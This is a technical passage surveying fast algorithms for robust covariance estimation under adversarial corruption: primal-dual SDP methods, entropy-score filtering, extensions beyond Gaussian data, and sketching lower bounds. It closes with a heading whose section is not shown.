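The conversion makes the running time depend heavily on ε. The solver must return a total weight of at least 1 − ε/10, because scaling a much smaller total up to 1 would push individual weights over the cap. With ε = 0.01, the solver must be accurate to about one part in a thousand. Its running time grows as a power of the inverse accuracy, and the whole algorithm takes Õ(Nd/ε⁶) steps. When only the variance is bounded, the original SDP needs to be solved only to within a constant factor, and Cheng and colleagues note that the power of 1/ε then comes only from the conversion.

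The new bound has a factor of 1/ε⁶, while the filter's bound is about Nd², so the new bound is smaller only when d exceeds 1/ε⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. That threshold is a million dimensions for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01, when one per cent of the data is corrupted. The theorem establishes how the running time grows with d for a fixed ε, but the filter has the better bound for datasets of ordinary size.

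### Working with lifted samples without writing them down

Cheng and colleagues ended the mean paper by asking whether the technique extends to covariances. Lifting had already reduced covariance estimation to mean estimation, but the mean algorithm, used as a black box, has to write down all the lifted samples. Its running time is then Õ(Nd²) times a power of 1/ε, which is at least d⁴ at the sample size that Frobenius accuracy requires. The 2019 covariance paper by Cheng and colleagues, with Woodruff as an additional author, avoids this running time by working with the solver's internal steps.

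The solver never needs the lifted samples themselves. In each iteration it needs the trace of exp(Ψ) and, for every i, the score (Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ exp(Ψ) (Zᵢ − ν), where

Ψ = Σᵢ wᵢ(Zᵢ − ν)(Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ.

(The cap on the weights adds a diagonal block to Ψ, and the exponential of that block is easy to compute exactly.) The guess ν now has d² coordinates, and Ψ is a d² × d² matrix. The paper computes the trace and all N scores from the original data in four steps. Let Y be the d × N matrix whose columns are the samples, rescaled as the refinement below specifies, and let Z be the d² × N matrix with columns Zᵢ = Yᵢ ⊗ Yᵢ.

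**Multiplying by Z.** For a vector s of N numbers, Zs is the sum of the lifted samples with coefficients sᵢ. Written as a d × d matrix instead of a long vector, this is

Σᵢ sᵢYᵢYᵢᵀ = Y·diag(s)·Yᵀ,

where diag(s) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of s. So one product of a d × N matrix with an N × d matrix gives Zs. The cost is T(N, d), the same as for one sample covariance.

**Multiplying by the transpose of Z.** The solver also needs Zᵀu for vectors u with d² coordinates. The transposition principle, which goes back to the 1950s, turns an algorithm for multiplying by Z into one for multiplying by Zᵀ. An algorithm that multiplies a vector by a matrix A, using only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, is a network of wires that scale, split and add. Reversing every wire turns splits into additions and additions into splits. The reversed network multiplies by Aᵀ and has almost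 the same number of operations. We can also check this case directly. If U is u written as a d × d matrix, entry i of Zᵀu is YᵢᵀUYᵢ, so we can compute UY and then take N inner products of length d. UY has a different shape from Y·diag(s)·Yᵀ, but Le Gall (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Rectangular Matrix Multiplication*, records the well-known fact that products of the two shapes take the same number of operations.

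Subtracting ν from every column of Z adds little work, since it only subtracts the same constant from every entry of Zᵀu and a multiple of ν from Zs. Multiplying a vector by Ψ therefore takes one multiplication by Zᵀ, a rescaling by the weights, and one multiplication by Z.

The solver approximates exp(Ψ/2) by a polynomial p(Ψ). The norm of Ψ is of order log(d)/ε, so a polynomial of degree of the same order gives a small relative error. The truncated Taylor series is one such polynomial, because its terms become negligible once their degree is several times the norm. The algorithm applies p(Ψ) to a vector by multiplying by Ψ about log(d)/ε times, without forming Ψ.

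**Reading off all the scores.** Each score is a squared length, because

(Zᵢ − ν)ᵀ exp(Ψ) (Zᵢ − ν) = ‖exp(Ψ/2)(Zᵢ − ν)‖².

Applying p(Ψ) to N vectors one by one would take far too long. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random matrix Q with about log(d)/ε² rows preserves the lengths of all the resulting vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The algorithm therefore applies p(Ψ) to each row of Q to get Q·p(Ψ), then multiplies this by the matrix of centred lifted samples. The second step takes one more multiplication of the transposed kind per row and gives one number for every sample. A sample's score is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The sum of the squared entries of Q·p(Ψ) approximates the trace of exp(Ψ).

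One iteration of the solver thus handles about log(d)/ε² rows, each of which takes about log(d)/ε multiplications by Ψ. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, this comes to about 48,000 multiplications. The number grows only like log²d, so one iteration takes Õ(T(N, d)/ε³) time.

### Refining an upper bound on Σ

The mean algorithm needs clean data with either known covariance or bounded variance. As in the covariance filter, rescaling by an upper bound on Σ bounds the variance of the lifted samples. Cheng and colleagues compute a sequence of upper bounds Σ₀, Σ₁, Σ₂, …, each tighter than the last. Kane had described a similar refinement in a 2018 talk, but that version may take a number of rounds proportional to the dimension.

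The algorithm computes a crude initial upper bound Σ₀ on Σ by discarding the εN longest samples, summing XXᵀ over the rest, and multiplying the sum by 2/N. At least (1 − 2ε)N clean samples remain, and losing a 2ε fraction of the clean data lowers the variance in any direction only slightly, so the factor of 2 is more than enough to keep Σ₀ above Σ. Since there are at most εN outliers, no remaining sample is longer than the longest clean one, so Σ₀ is at most κ·poly(d) times Σ.

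Each refinement round does the following.

1. Rescale every sample to Y = Σ_t^(-1/2)X.
2. Run the mean algorithm on the lifted samples Y ⊗ Y, using the implicit products, to get a d × d matrix B. This estimates Σ_t^(-1/2) Σ Σ_t^(-1/2), the covariance of the rescaled clean data.
3. Undo the rescaling, which gives the estimate Σ̂ = Σ_t^(1/2) B Σ_t^(1/2).
4. If B has Frobenius error at most a, then Σ lies between Σ̂ − aΣ_t and Σ̂ + aΣ_t. Take Σ_{t+1} = Σ̂ + aΣ_t as the new upper bound.

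The rounds come in two phases, which differ in how small the error a can be. In the coarse phase, the algorithm knows only that the clean lifted samples have covariance at most 2I. It uses the mean algorithm for bounded variance, so a is of order √ε, and the new bound satisfies

Σ ≤ Σ_{t+1} ≤ Σ + O(√ε)Σ_t.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and the constant set to 1, √ε = 0.01, so if Σ_t is at most K times Σ, then Σ_{t+1} is at most 1 + 0.01K times Σ. Starting from K = 10¹⁰, this bound falls to about 10⁸, 10⁶, 10⁴, 101, 2.01, 1.02 and 1.01, where it stops improving. In general, K starts at κ·poly(d), so O(log κ + log d) rounds are enough. A smaller ε helps, because each round divides K by about 1/√ε while K is large.

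The fine phase begins when Σ_t is at most (1 + τ_t)Σ for some τ_t of order √ε. The rescaled clean data now have covariance close to I, and by the Gaussian identity their lifted samples have covariance within order τ_t of 2I. The algorithm can treat the lifted covariance as almost known and apply a much stricter test for excess variance. It tolerates an excess of order τ_t + ε log²(1/ε), where the logarithmic term allows for clean samples that the adversary deleted from the tails. Outliers that stay below that excess can shift the mean by at most the square root of ε times the excess, which gives

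τ_{t+1} = O(√(ετ_t) + ε log(1/ε)).

Cheng and colleagues extended the existing analysis of the mean algorithm to handle a covariance that is only approximately known and tails as heavy as those of squared Gaussians.

With constants set to 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, ε log(1/ε) is 0.00092, and the fine phase starts at τ = 0.01. The next value of τ is √(10⁻⁴ × 0.01) + 0.00092 = 0.0019. The one after that is 0.0014, and the sequence settles at about 0.0013, so two or three rounds give nearly all the improvement. In general, the first term of the formula roughly reduces τ/ε to its square root in each round, so O(log log(1/ε)) rounds are enough. A final run of the mean algorithm with the last bound gives the output.

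The algorithm has several nested loops. Each refinement round moves the guess ν about log d times, each guess requires a binary search over ρ, each step of the search runs the solver, and each solver iteration multiplies by Ψ many times. Apart from powers of 1/ε, each loop contributes only logarithmic factors.

### The two theorems

The main theorem of the 2019 paper concerns the relative error. Let the clean data come from N(0, Σ), let ε be below a fixed constant, and let N be of order d²/ε² up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the algorithm outputs a Σ̂ with relative Frobenius error

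‖Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I‖_F ≤ O(ε log(1/ε))

in time Õ(d^3.26 log κ)/ε⁸. The filter and the convex programme of 2016 have the same error.

The factor log κ comes from the number of coarse rounds. It is small for most matrices, since a condition number of a million contributes a factor of at most about 14. But κ can be exponential in d when some coordinates are almost exact linear combinations of others. The factor is then of order d, and the running time becomes d^4.26.

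A companion theorem removes κ but guarantees only the plain error,

‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F ≤ O(ε log(1/ε))·‖Σ‖,

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, in time Õ(d^3.26)/poly(ε). Such a bound still permits large relative errors in directions of small variance.

Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴. After O(log d) coarse rounds, the plain error is of order √ε = 0.01, whatever the condition number. The algorithm then sets aside the directions in which the estimated variance is above about 0.01 and runs the coarse phase again on the rest. No variance there is much above 0.01, so the error drops to about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This second estimate separates the directions of medium variance, between about 0.0001 and 0.01, from those of small variance.

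In the large and medium directions together, the condition number is at most of order 1/ε, so the algorithm for relative error runs there with only a log(1/ε) factor in its running time. The second estimate is already accurate enough for the small directions and for the covariances between small and medium ones. To estimate the remaining covariances, those between large and small directions, the algorithm shrinks the large and medium directions until every variance is of order ε, runs the coarse phase on the result, and scales the relevant block back up.

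### What the running time means

The exponent 3.26 comes from Le Gall's method of 2012. The robust algorithm uses matrix multiplication only as a subroutine, so faster multiplication speeds it up. By September 2026 the exponent had fallen only to 3.2501, the figure listed in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, extended the proof to rectangular matrices. This lowers the exponent for the d × d² shape to 3.125 and the time in the 2019 theorem to Õ(d^3.125 log κ)/ε⁸.

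The implicit method is faster than the black-box method only with fast matrix multiplication, whose hidden constants are too large for practical use. With ordinary multiplication, each implicit product takes Nd² steps, or d⁴ when N = d², as many as computing the sample covariance or multiplying by the explicit lifted samples. The implicit method would still save memory. For d = 1,000 and N = d², the data take up 8 gigabytes and the lifted samples 8 terabytes.

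The factor 1/ε⁸ is a separate obstacle. It is 10⁸ for ε = 0.1 and 10¹⁶ for ε = 0.01. Four parts of the algorithm contribute to it:

- the number of samples, d²/ε², contributes 1/ε²;
- the degree of the polynomial contributes 1/ε;
- the number of random rows contributes 1/ε²;
- the number of solver iterations contributes 1/ε³.

The 1/ε² from the number of samples is the only factor of 1/ε that also appears in the cost of computing the sample covariance. The counts below are for d = 1,000 and d²/ε² samples. They use the 2019 exponent and omit constants, logarithms and κ. The row for the filter assumes the worst case of d² rounds, with one fast matrix multiplication per round.

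| Method | Steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | d^3.26/ε² | 10^11.8 | 10^13.8 |
| Covariance filter of 2016 | d^5.26/ε² | 10^17.8 | 10^19.8 |
| Primal-dual method as a black box | d⁴/ε⁸ | 10^20 | 10^28 |
| Primal-dual method with implicit products | d^3.26/ε⁸ | 10^17.8 | 10^25.8 |

At a billion steps per second, computing the sample covariance would take ten minutes for ε = 0.1 and 17 hours for ε = 0.01. The primal-dual method would take 19 years for ε = 0.1 and about two billion years for ε = 0.01.

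The last row improves on the filter's only when 1/ε⁶ is smaller than d², or equivalently when d is larger than 1/ε³. This requires more than 1,000 dimensions for ε = 0.1 and more than a million for ε = 0.01. The comparison also favours the primal-dual method, because it uses the filter's worst case of d² rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised filters typically stop after a small constant number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. The factor 1/ε⁶ is part of how the solver works, and it is not clear that easy data reduce it.

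## Removing the cost of a small corrupted fraction in 2020

The primal-dual method needs few rounds, but its running time contains a factor of 1/ε⁸, so it is slowest when only a small fraction of the data is corrupted. The 2016 filter avoids this factor but may need d rounds for a mean and d² for a covariance. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), Dong, Hopkins and Li found a way to score outliers that avoids both problems for means. Li and Ye extended it to covariances in 2020.

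### One score for many directions

The University of Washington's *Lecture 14* (2025) gives a worst-case example for the plain filter. The clean data have mean zero and covariance I. The adversary divides its outliers equally among the d coordinate axes and puts those on axis i at distance 10i√(d/ε) from the origin, half on each side. This raises the variance along axis i to about 100i². In each round, the top eigenvector points along the last axis that still has outliers. The outliers on all other axes have coordinate zero in that direction, so the filter removes only one group per round and needs d rounds.

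Scoring each point by its squared length would expose all d groups at once, because even the nearest outlier is 10/√ε times as long as a typical clean sample. But this score fails if all the outliers are at distance 10/√ε along a single axis. For example, when ε = 0.01, that distance is 100, which is also the typical length of a clean sample in 10,000 dimensions. These outliers stand out immediately along the top eigenvector.

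Dong and colleagues interpolate between the two scores. Let U be a d × d matrix with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Like the dual matrix of the primal-dual method, it amounts to a set of perpendicular directions with shares that add up to 1. They choose U to

maximise α·tr(UΣ̂) + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

The term tr(UΣ̂) is large when U favours directions of high variance. S(U) is the entropy of the shares, known in quantum mechanics as the von Neumann entropy, and it is large when the shares are spread over many directions. If Σ̂ has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the best share for direction j is proportional to exp(αλⱼ), so

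U = exp(αΣ̂) / tr exp(αΣ̂).

The entropy score of a sample is then

sᵢ = (Xᵢ − m)ᵀ U (Xᵢ − m),

where m is the current mean. When α = 0, U is I/d and the score is the squared length divided by d. As α grows, U concentrates on the top eigenvector and the score becomes the one that the plain filter uses.

The algorithm for means gives every sample a weight and works in epochs, each of which lowers the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance by at least a quarter. Let C₀ be the weighted covariance at the start of an epoch, C₁, C₂, … the covariances after each round, and α = 1/‖C₀‖, where ‖C₀‖ is the largest eigenvalue. In each round, the algorithm

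1. computes U from the accumulated covariances, as exp(α(C₁ + … + C_t)) divided by its trace;
2. scores all samples with this U and takes the weighted average of the scores;
3. leaves the weights alone if this average is at most ‖C₀‖/3, and otherwise lowers the weights of high-scoring samples until the average is at most a third of what it was.

Lowering weights this way is safe because clean samples have an average score of at most about 1 for any U. Their variance is at most 1 in every direction, and the shares in U add up to 1. When the average score over all the data is much larger than 1, nearly all of it comes from outliers, so the procedure removes more weight from them than from clean samples.

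For example, suppose d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, with the outliers split evenly among ten axes at distance ±100. Every point then has length about 100. The variance is about 11 along each of the ten axes and 0.99 along the other 9,990. Initially U = I/d, so outliers and clean samples both score about 1 and the algorithm leaves the weights unchanged. Each further round multiplies an outlier axis's share of U by about 2.5 relative to an ordinary axis. After seven rounds the ten axes hold 37 per cent of U. An outlier then scores about 370 and a clean sample about 1, so a single filtering step can suppress all ten groups.

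The plain filter would need at most ten rounds here, so the saving is small. But suppose there are 1,000 groups at distance 1,000, each of which again adds 10 to the variance along its own axis. The plain filter may now need 1,000 rounds, while the entropy score passes the filtering threshold after two. (These examples ignore the constants in the proofs, which stop filtering once the top eigenvalue is below about 100.)

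### Why O(log d) rounds are enough

The accumulated exponential is the update rule of the matrix multiplicative weights method, a general procedure for choosing directions one round at a time. A standard bound for that method implies that, after T rounds,

‖C₁ + … + C_T‖ ≤ 2·(sum of the T average scores after filtering) + ‖C₀‖ log d.

Every average score on the right is at most ‖C₀‖/3, either because it was already that small or because the filtering step reduced it. On the left, the weights only ever fall, so no covariance in the sum is smaller in any direction than the last one, C_T, and the left side is at least T‖C_T‖. Dividing by T gives

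‖C_T‖ ≤ (2/3 + (log d)/T)·‖C₀‖,

and T = 20 log d rounds bring the top eigenvalue below three quarters of its starting value. The log d is the entropy of a uniform distribution over d directions, and it measures what the algorithm pays for starting without any information about where the outliers lie.

If the algorithm first discards points farther out than about √(d/ε), the outliers can raise the variance in any direction by at most about d. For d = 10,000, reducing this from 10,000 to 100 takes at most about 3,000 rounds (16 epochs of at most 184 rounds each), compared with a worst case of 10,000 for the plain filter. For d = 1,000,000, the bounds are about 9,000 rounds and 1,000,000 for the plain filter.

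The epochs are necessary, according to the University of Washington notes. Because α is the inverse of the largest variance, a direction with a much smaller variance hardly affects U until the larger variances have come down.

The scores can be off by a factor of 1.1 in either direction without affecting more than the constants in the argument, so the algorithm approximates them using a low-degree polynomial in place of the exponential and O(log d) random projections. Computing one set of scores then takes Õ(Nd) steps, and so does the whole algorithm. With d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, its error is of order √ε when the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and of order ε√log(1/ε) when they have identity covariance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The best earlier running time was the smaller of Nd² and Nd/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

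Depersin and Lecué achieved nearly linear running time for the bounded-variance case at about the same time, still using packing and covering solvers. Dong and colleagues point out that Depersin and Lecué's method implicitly reduces any smaller ε to 1/100 by averaging the samples in random groups of size 1/(100ε). Each outlier affects only its own group, so at most one per cent of the averages are bad, and the clean averages have variance at most 100ε. A solver built for ε = 0.01 then has error of order √(0.01 × 100ε) = √ε, with no power of 1/ε in its running time. But the error is still of order √ε when the clean data are Gaussian, which is too large for the fine rounds of covariance estimation.

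### Entropy scores for covariances

Li and Ye keep the coarse and fine rounds of Cheng et al.'s algorithm but replace every SDP solve with entropy filtering of the lifted samples.

In the coarse rounds, the clean lifted samples have covariance at most 2I after rescaling by an upper bound, so the bounded-variance algorithm applies without a new analysis of the filter. The fine rounds are harder because the mean algorithm of Dong and colleagues requires clean data with exactly the identity covariance and Gaussian-like tails. Lifted samples have covariance only within 6τ of 2I when Σ is within τ of I, and they have the heavier tails of squared Gaussians.

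Li and Ye handle both problems through the excess variance that clean data alone can produce. If the filter tolerates an excess ξ, the remaining outliers can shift the mean by about √(εξ). For lifted samples, ξ has two main parts:

- a term of order τ, for the unknown part of the covariance;
- a term of order ε log²(1/ε), for the tails. In any direction, the most extreme ε-fraction of clean lifted samples has an average squared projection of order log²(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for a Gaussian. For ε = 0.01 these are about 21 and 4.6.

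The resulting error is of order √(ετ) + ε log(1/ε). This is the same recursion as in the 2019 algorithm, and O(log log(1/ε)) fine rounds are again enough.

Constant-factor approximations of the scores are not accurate enough for this test when the covariance is close to the identity (after dividing by 2). The average score is then close to 1, and the algorithm has to detect an excess of, for example, 0.05, which a ten per cent error in the average would hide. Li and Ye therefore estimate the excess separately. They use the same random projections for the scores and for the trace of the exponential that they divide the scores by, so the errors cancel exactly when the covariance is the identity. The remaining error is proportional to the excess, so constant relative accuracy is enough.

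Like Cheng and colleagues, Li and Ye compute the scores without writing down the lifted samples, but they use far fewer matrix products. The 2019 algorithm needs about log(d)/ε² random rows and a polynomial of degree about log(d)/ε, while Li and Ye need about log d rows and a degree of about log d. In their algorithm, each multiplication by the accumulated sum involves up to log d covariance matrices, which adds another factor of log d. With d = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, Li and Ye's algorithm needs about 330 multiplications by a covariance matrix for any ε, while the 2019 algorithm needs about 48,000 when ε = 0.1 and 48 million when ε = 0.01.

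Of the four sources of the factor 1/ε⁸, only the number of samples remains. The theorem is as follows. Let the clean data come from N(0, Σ), let ε be below a fixed constant, and let N be of order d²/ε². With probability at least 0.99, the algorithm outputs a Σ̂ with

‖Σ^(-1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(-1/2) − I‖_F ≤ O(ε log(1/ε))

in time Õ(T(N, d) log κ).

When the mean is also unknown, Li and Ye make the same two passes as the 2016 filter, with the entropy-score algorithm for means in the second, and learn any Gaussian to total variation distance O(ε log(1/ε)) in the same time. The error depends heavily on the rescaling by Σ̂ before the second pass. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) uses the entropy-score algorithm for means without this rescaling, because its roughly d samples, up to logarithmic factors, are too few to estimate Σ in Frobenius norm. Its error, measured relative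 to the true covariance, is of order √(εκ). For ε = 0.01 and κ = 100, this is 1, no better than guessing a point one standard deviation from the true mean.

### What "for free" leaves out

Li and Ye conclude that robustness comes essentially "for free" when Σ is reasonably conditioned. This is right about the exponents, but several sources of overhead remain in practice.

The largest remaining overhead is probably in the logarithmic factors that Õ hides. Multiplying the bounds in the paper by Li and Ye gives six factors of log d. One comes from the coarse rounds, two from the sets of scores that each round needs, and three from computing one set. For d = 1,000, with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, the algorithm takes about 100,000 times as long as computing the sample covariance. The 2016 filter can take d² rounds, or a million times as long as the sample covariance, so in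 the worst case the newer algorithm is only about ten times faster. At d = 10,000 it is more than a hundred times faster. These are worst-case bounds, and real data may need far fewer rounds. Two NeurIPS reviewers asked for experiments, one of them for a comparison of running times with the 2019 algorithm, but the paper contains no experiments.

A reviewer also asked why κ appears at all. The algorithm starts from a crude upper bound that can overstate the variance in some directions by a factor of κ times a power of d. Each coarse round reduces the overstatement only by a factor of about 1/√ε, so a larger κ can require more rounds. The sample covariance needs no such rounds because it transforms correctly under any change of units.

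A small change should make the factor log κ nearly harmless. The coarse rounds aim only for an error of order √ε, and by Li and Ye's concentration bounds about d²/ε samples are enough for that. The algorithm could therefore run these rounds on a random ε-fraction of the data, since the adversary cannot know in advance which samples the algorithm will draw. The factor log κ would then multiply only an ε-fraction of the work, and would matter only once it exceeded about 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, that means a condition number above e¹⁰⁰.

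No published algorithm appears to remove κ entirely while keeping the relative Frobenius error and the near-matrix-multiplication time. Related results get part of the way:

- The version by Cheng and colleagues whose running time does not depend on κ bounds only the plain error.
- Ostrovskii and Rudi (2019), in *Affine Invariant Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, treat heavy-tailed data without an adversary and reach relative spectral error in time d²N + d³ log κ, up to constants. Here log κ is attached to a separate term, which is smaller than the cost of the schoolbook sample covariance whenever N is above d log κ.
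- Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, do allow an adversary, and their time bound of (N + d)^(ω + 1/2) does not contain κ. But ε must be well below 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000, and the guarantee is a relative spectral error of 1/2.

Li and Ye require ε to be below some constant but do not try to determine how large that constant can be, so their theorem gives no breakdown point. They also leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can remove the factor log(1/ε) from the error in Huber's weaker model, as a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm already could. The assumption that the clean data are Gaussian is a more serious restriction, and it has received the most attention since.

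### Clean data that are not Gaussian

The fine rounds rely on Isserlis' theorem, which gives the covariance of the lifted samples for Gaussian data once Σ is approximately known. For most other distributions, Σ does not determine the fourth moments, so a moderate excess of variance in the lifted space may occur without corruption.

*Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (Novikov, 2025) achieves the Gaussian error for elliptical distributions. An elliptical sample has the form X = μ + ξAU, where the vector μ and matrix A are fixed, U is uniform on the unit sphere, and ξ is a random positive length independent of U. The class includes the multivariate Laplace and Student distributions, as well as the Cauchy distribution, which has no covariance. The paper estimates the scatter matrix Σ = AAᵀ, which is defined up to scale and is proportional to the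 covariance if one exists.

After paired differences remove μ, Novikov rescales every sample to length √d. This cancels ξ, so the rescaled samples are distributed as if the original data had been Gaussian with covariance Σ. Their covariance Σ′ has the same eigenvectors as Σ. When Σ is scaled to have trace d, the eigenvalues of the two matrices differ by a relative amount of order 1/r, where the effective rank r is the sum of Σ's eigenvalues divided by the largest.

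Novikov then estimates Σ′ in three steps, each on fresh samples and after rescaling by the previous estimate.

1. A sum-of-squares algorithm, which solves a large SDP, finds an estimate with a small constant spectral error. After rescaling, r is of order d.
2. A filter looks for excess variance only along squared projections (uᵀX)², and brings the spectral error down to order ε log(1/ε).
3. An ordinary filter on lifted samples reaches the same order of error in Frobenius norm.

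The middle step is needed because the fourth moments of the rescaled samples still depend on Σ. Over general quadratic polynomials, this dependence can be as large as the distance from Σ to I, and a spectral error of order √ε would be too large for the final filter. Along squared projections, the dependence is only of order 1/d. Finding the worst squared projection is a hard optimisation problem, so Novikov solves an SDP relaxation of it.

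With about d² log⁵(d)/ε² samples, the error in Frobenius norm is of order ε log(1/ε), as in the Gaussian case. The effective rank must be at least of order log d, and ε must be at least of order log(d)/√d, because for smaller ε the difference between Σ and Σ′ would dominate the error. Even if the constant is 1, ε = 0.01 requires about two million dimensions. For spectral error, ε only has to be at least of order log(d)/d, so with the same constant and ε, about 650 dimensions are enough.

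Novikov's algorithm also estimates the covariance itself when the squared length of a sample concentrates well enough to fix the scale. For elliptical distributions with exponential tails, such as the Laplace, the spectral error is again of order ε log(1/ε), whereas in one dimension the error would be of order ε log²(1/ε). In high dimension the heavy tail comes from ξ, which all coordinates of a sample share and which can be estimated from the sample's length.

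The running time is polynomial in N, with no stated exponent. The relaxation in the middle step uses d² × d² matrices. Writing one down takes d⁴ steps, and solving the SDP takes more. For fixed ε, d⁴ is already a higher power of d than the roughly d^3.25 that Li and Ye give for computing the sample covariance of d² samples.

Log-concave distributions form another natural class. Their density is exp(−V) for a convex function V, as for Gaussian and exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. Storozhenko (2026), in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, proves that their moments have certificates that an SDP can find. For such a distribution with mean zero and covariance I, and for every even m, the polynomial

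(cm)^m ‖v‖^m − E[(vᵀX)^m]

is a sum of squares of other polynomials, where c is a fixed constant. So no direction v has an m-th moment above (cm)^m, and there is an algebraic proof of this that does not involve checking directions one by one.

An estimator can use the certificates by searching for a replacement dataset that agrees with the observed one on all but εN points and has certified moments relative to its own covariance. The clean samples qualify, and any two qualifying datasets differ in at most 2εN points. The moment bound limits how much variance so few points can contribute, so their covariances must be close in every direction. The relative spectral error is of order m²ε^(1 − 2/m).

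For m = 4 this is of order √ε, which earlier fourth-moment certificates already gave. A larger m improves the power of ε, but the number of samples grows like (md/ε) to a power proportional to m. With d = 100, ε = 10⁻⁴, m = 4 and all constants set to 1, that is about 10²⁶ samples, compared with 10¹² for d²/ε². Earlier certificates for large m also gave bounds that were worse by a factor that grew slowly with d, and Storozhenko removes this factor.

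| Clean data | Algorithm | Samples | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Li and Ye | d²/ε² | Frobenius, ε log(1/ε) | Õ(T(N, d) log κ) |
| Elliptical, up to scale | Novikov | d² log⁵(d)/ε² | Frobenius, ε log(1/ε) | polynomial in N |
| Log-concave, fixed m | Storozhenko | (md/ε)^O(m) | spectral, m²ε^(1 − 2/m) | (Nd)^poly(m) |
| Log-concave, m of order log(1/ε) | Storozhenko | quasi-polynomial | spectral, ε log²(1/ε) | quasi-polynomial |

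Novikov describes a similar result in Frobenius norm for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any smooth function is at most a constant times its average squared gradient. The error is of order t²ε^(1 − 1/t) with d^poly(t) samples and time, so both are again quasi-polynomial when the error is near-optimal.

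## Whether robust estimation can be faster than matrix multiplication

The primal-dual algorithm of 2019 and the entropy-score algorithm of 2020 both take about as long as multiplying the data matrix by its transpose, up to logarithmic factors and, for the 2019 algorithm, powers of 1/ε. Cheng and colleagues asked whether a robust algorithm could be faster, and gave evidence that a faster one would need new techniques. Their evidence concerns only the power of d in the running time, for N = d² samples and constant ε and κ.

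### The clean problem

A robust algorithm must also work on data without outliers. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1, the algorithm's estimate on such data is within a constant Frobenius distance of Σ, and so is the sample covariance of d² samples. The two estimates are therefore within a constant distance of each other, so any robust algorithm that outputs a matrix also approximates the sample covariance of clean data. Nobody knows how to do that in less time than it takes to multiply a d × d² matrix by a d² × d matrix, and Li and Ye think an improvement is unlikely without faster rectangular multiplication.

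Computing the sample covariance is known to be as hard as matrix multiplication only when the result must be exact. If the first d/2 rows of the data matrix form a matrix A and the other rows a matrix B, then one corner of the data matrix times its transpose is ABᵀ, so an exact algorithm could multiply any two matrices of half the size. An estimator has more freedom, because the data are random and each entry may be off by about 1/d, which is as large as the sampling noise in that entry. No theorem rules out using this freedom to save time. An algorithm that used it to approximate the sample covariance without forming the product would remove the obstacle to robust estimation faster than matrix multiplication. A faster way to multiply matrices would leave that obstacle in place, since it would speed up both the ordinary estimate and the robust ones.

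### Compressing the samples first

One way to use this freedom is to replace the N samples with a smaller number t of random combinations of them, such as sums with random signs, and compute the covariance of those. This is called oblivious sketching because the algorithm chooses the combinations without looking at the data. Some families of combinations can be computed very quickly, so nearly all the running time would go to the smaller matrix product that gives their covariance.

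For data with covariance near I, the standard bound on the Frobenius error added by sketching the samples down to t points is of order d/√t. With d = 10,000, compressing 10⁸ samples to 10,000 points gives a bound of order 100. The identity matrix has Frobenius norm 100, so estimating the covariance as zero would give about the same error. Reducing the bound to a constant requires t of order d², which in this example is 10⁸, the original number of samples.

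Cheng and colleagues proved that any oblivious sketch that keeps the error below a suitable constant needs at least order d²/log d points, so a cleverer choice of combinations wouldn't help much. They showed that a smaller sketch with the same accuracy would let two people communicate using fewer bits than their task requires.

Let every entry of the data be a random sign, scaled by a constant. Each coordinate then has a row of d² signs, one per sample. Alice holds the rows of the first d/2 coordinates and Bob holds the rest. The covariance between one of Alice's coordinates and one of Bob's is the inner product of their rows divided by d², which is typically about ±1/d. There are d²/4 such covariances. A sketch that got many of their signs wrong would have constant error in Frobenius norm, so an accurate sketch must get at least 24 in 25 of the signs right.

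Deciding whether two rows of random signs have a positive or a negative inner product is the Gap-Hamming problem. If Alice holds one row and Bob the other, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to the row length. Now suppose Alice holds d/2 rows and may send Bob only one message, without knowing which of her rows he has picked. Her message has to work for every row, so it needs order d × d² = d³ bits, about as many as her data contain.

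A sketch would give them a shorter message. Alice and Bob use shared random numbers to draw the same combinations. Alice applies them to her rows, rounds the t·d/2 results to about log d bits each, and sends them. Bob applies the same combinations to his rows, computes the sketched covariance, and reads off the sign he wants, which is correct with probability above 3/5. The message must have order d³ bits, so t·d·log d is at least of order d³, which gives the bound on t. The bound holds for any estimate Bob computes from the sketch.

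The paper gives the lemma's permitted squared error as 4·25·2000², or 4 × 10⁸, but the step about signs works only with the reciprocal, which corresponds to a Frobenius error of about 0.00005. For Gaussian data, a shorter argument avoids both this restriction to very small errors and the logarithm. A linear combination of independent Gaussian samples is Gaussian with a covariance proportional to Σ, so t combinations carry no more information about Σ than t fresh samples do. No estimator achieves an error below order d/√t from t samples, so any constant error requires t of order d².

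This theorem is unconditional, but it applies to only one technique. It does not cover compression that depends on the data, which can be far stronger. For example, the square root of the sample covariance is a d × d matrix that reproduces the sample covariance exactly when multiplied by itself, but the obvious way to find it starts by computing the sample covariance. The theorem also does not cover algebraic shortcuts such as fast matrix multiplication, which is faster than the schoolbook method without reducing the number of samples.

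### Asking only for weights

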